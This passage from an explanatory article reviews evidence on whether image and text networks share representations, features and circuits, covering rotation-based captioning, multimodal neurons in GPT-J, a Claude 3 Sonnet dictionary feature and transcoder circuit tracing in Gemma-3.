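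*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) uses a rotation to map image vectors to caption vectors. The researchers first trained a decoder on text alone to reconstruct a caption from its vector. They then fitted a rotation from DINOv2's image vectors to the caption vectors, the only step that used images with captions, and ran the decoder on rotated image vectors. The resulting captions for 1,000 test photographs scored 0.396 on a common measure of overlap with human captions, nine times the score with a random rotation. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so the two spaces must already have similar layouts in the respects that matter for a short caption. This is compatible with the claim that full alignment is impossible, because a caption such as "a dog runs on a beach" needs only a little of what DINOv2 represents.

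### From similar neighbours to shared features and circuits

Two networks can give each item the same nearest neighbours without representing the same features. In a small collection where every fish is in water and no other animal is, one network might group the fish by their shape and another by the water. Both would give the fish the same neighbours, and only a picture like one of a fish on a plate would reveal the difference. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

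Two networks can share a feature without sharing the circuit that computes it. An image network may recognize a spider by its legs and body, while a language model recognizes the word from its tokens, so the computations that lead to "spider" must be different. At most, the networks could use the feature in similar ways afterwards. Evidence for shared features or circuits has to come from looking inside the networks and, where possible, intervening on them.

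Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Jack Merullo and colleagues fed image vectors from an image network into a language model through a single linear projection. The combined system could describe images and answer questions about them, so the language model can use information from image vectors after a very simple conversion. But the projection was trained on images with captions, and it could have learned to produce input that makes the language model write the right words, even if the two networks share no features.

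*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann et al., 2023) examined a system in which a projection passed the output of an image network trained without text to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. The projection's output didn't correspond to words that describe the image. The translation into words happened deeper in GPT-J, where single MLP neurons responded to parts of an image, such as a horse, and raised the probability of related words. Switching such neurons off changed the captions. GPT-J's existing neurons could therefore also process image information, which is better evidence for shared features than neighbour overlap is. However, this doesn't show that the image network has matching neurons of its own.

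Anthropic trained a sparse dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations from text alone, and its Golden Gate Bridge feature still responded to photographs of the bridge. The dictionary can't have created this connection between text and photographs, so the model must represent both along a similar direction. But Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from images as well as text, so the feature doesn't show that separately trained image and text networks would arrive at the same representations.

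For circuits, the evidence also comes from a model that handles both. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, studied Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google. An image encoder, which had learned from captions much as CLIP did, turns each picture into 256 tokens, and a transformer with 34 layers processes them together with the text. The researchers replaced each MLP layer with a *transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the same activations. They then built attribution graphs, in which the influence of one feature on another is

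$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection for that particular input. Features at image tokens are hard to name because the tokens aren't words, so the researchers used maps of the image encoder's attention to see which part of the picture each token depends on.

They report that features for both how a thing looks and what it means appear only in the higher layers. Features for similar-looking things also tend to be active together, and the researchers conclude that the language part of the model keeps a separate visual space. If so, images and text follow partly different routes through the same network before they meet. One example is an association between Mars and a space shuttle. In another, the researchers trace why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand.

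To test the circuits, the researchers changed the activations of features, and moved parts of one circuit into another to see whether the behaviour moved too. They report that these tests confirm the circuits cause the behaviour. However, they ran the tests on the version with transcoders, which only approximates the original model, and judged the changes in its answers by inspection. People also chose and grouped the features by hand. Gemma learned from images and text together, so a circuit it uses for both could be a product of that training. To find out whether separate training leads to shared circuits, researchers would have to compare how matching features connect in an image network and a language model that had never learned from each other's data.
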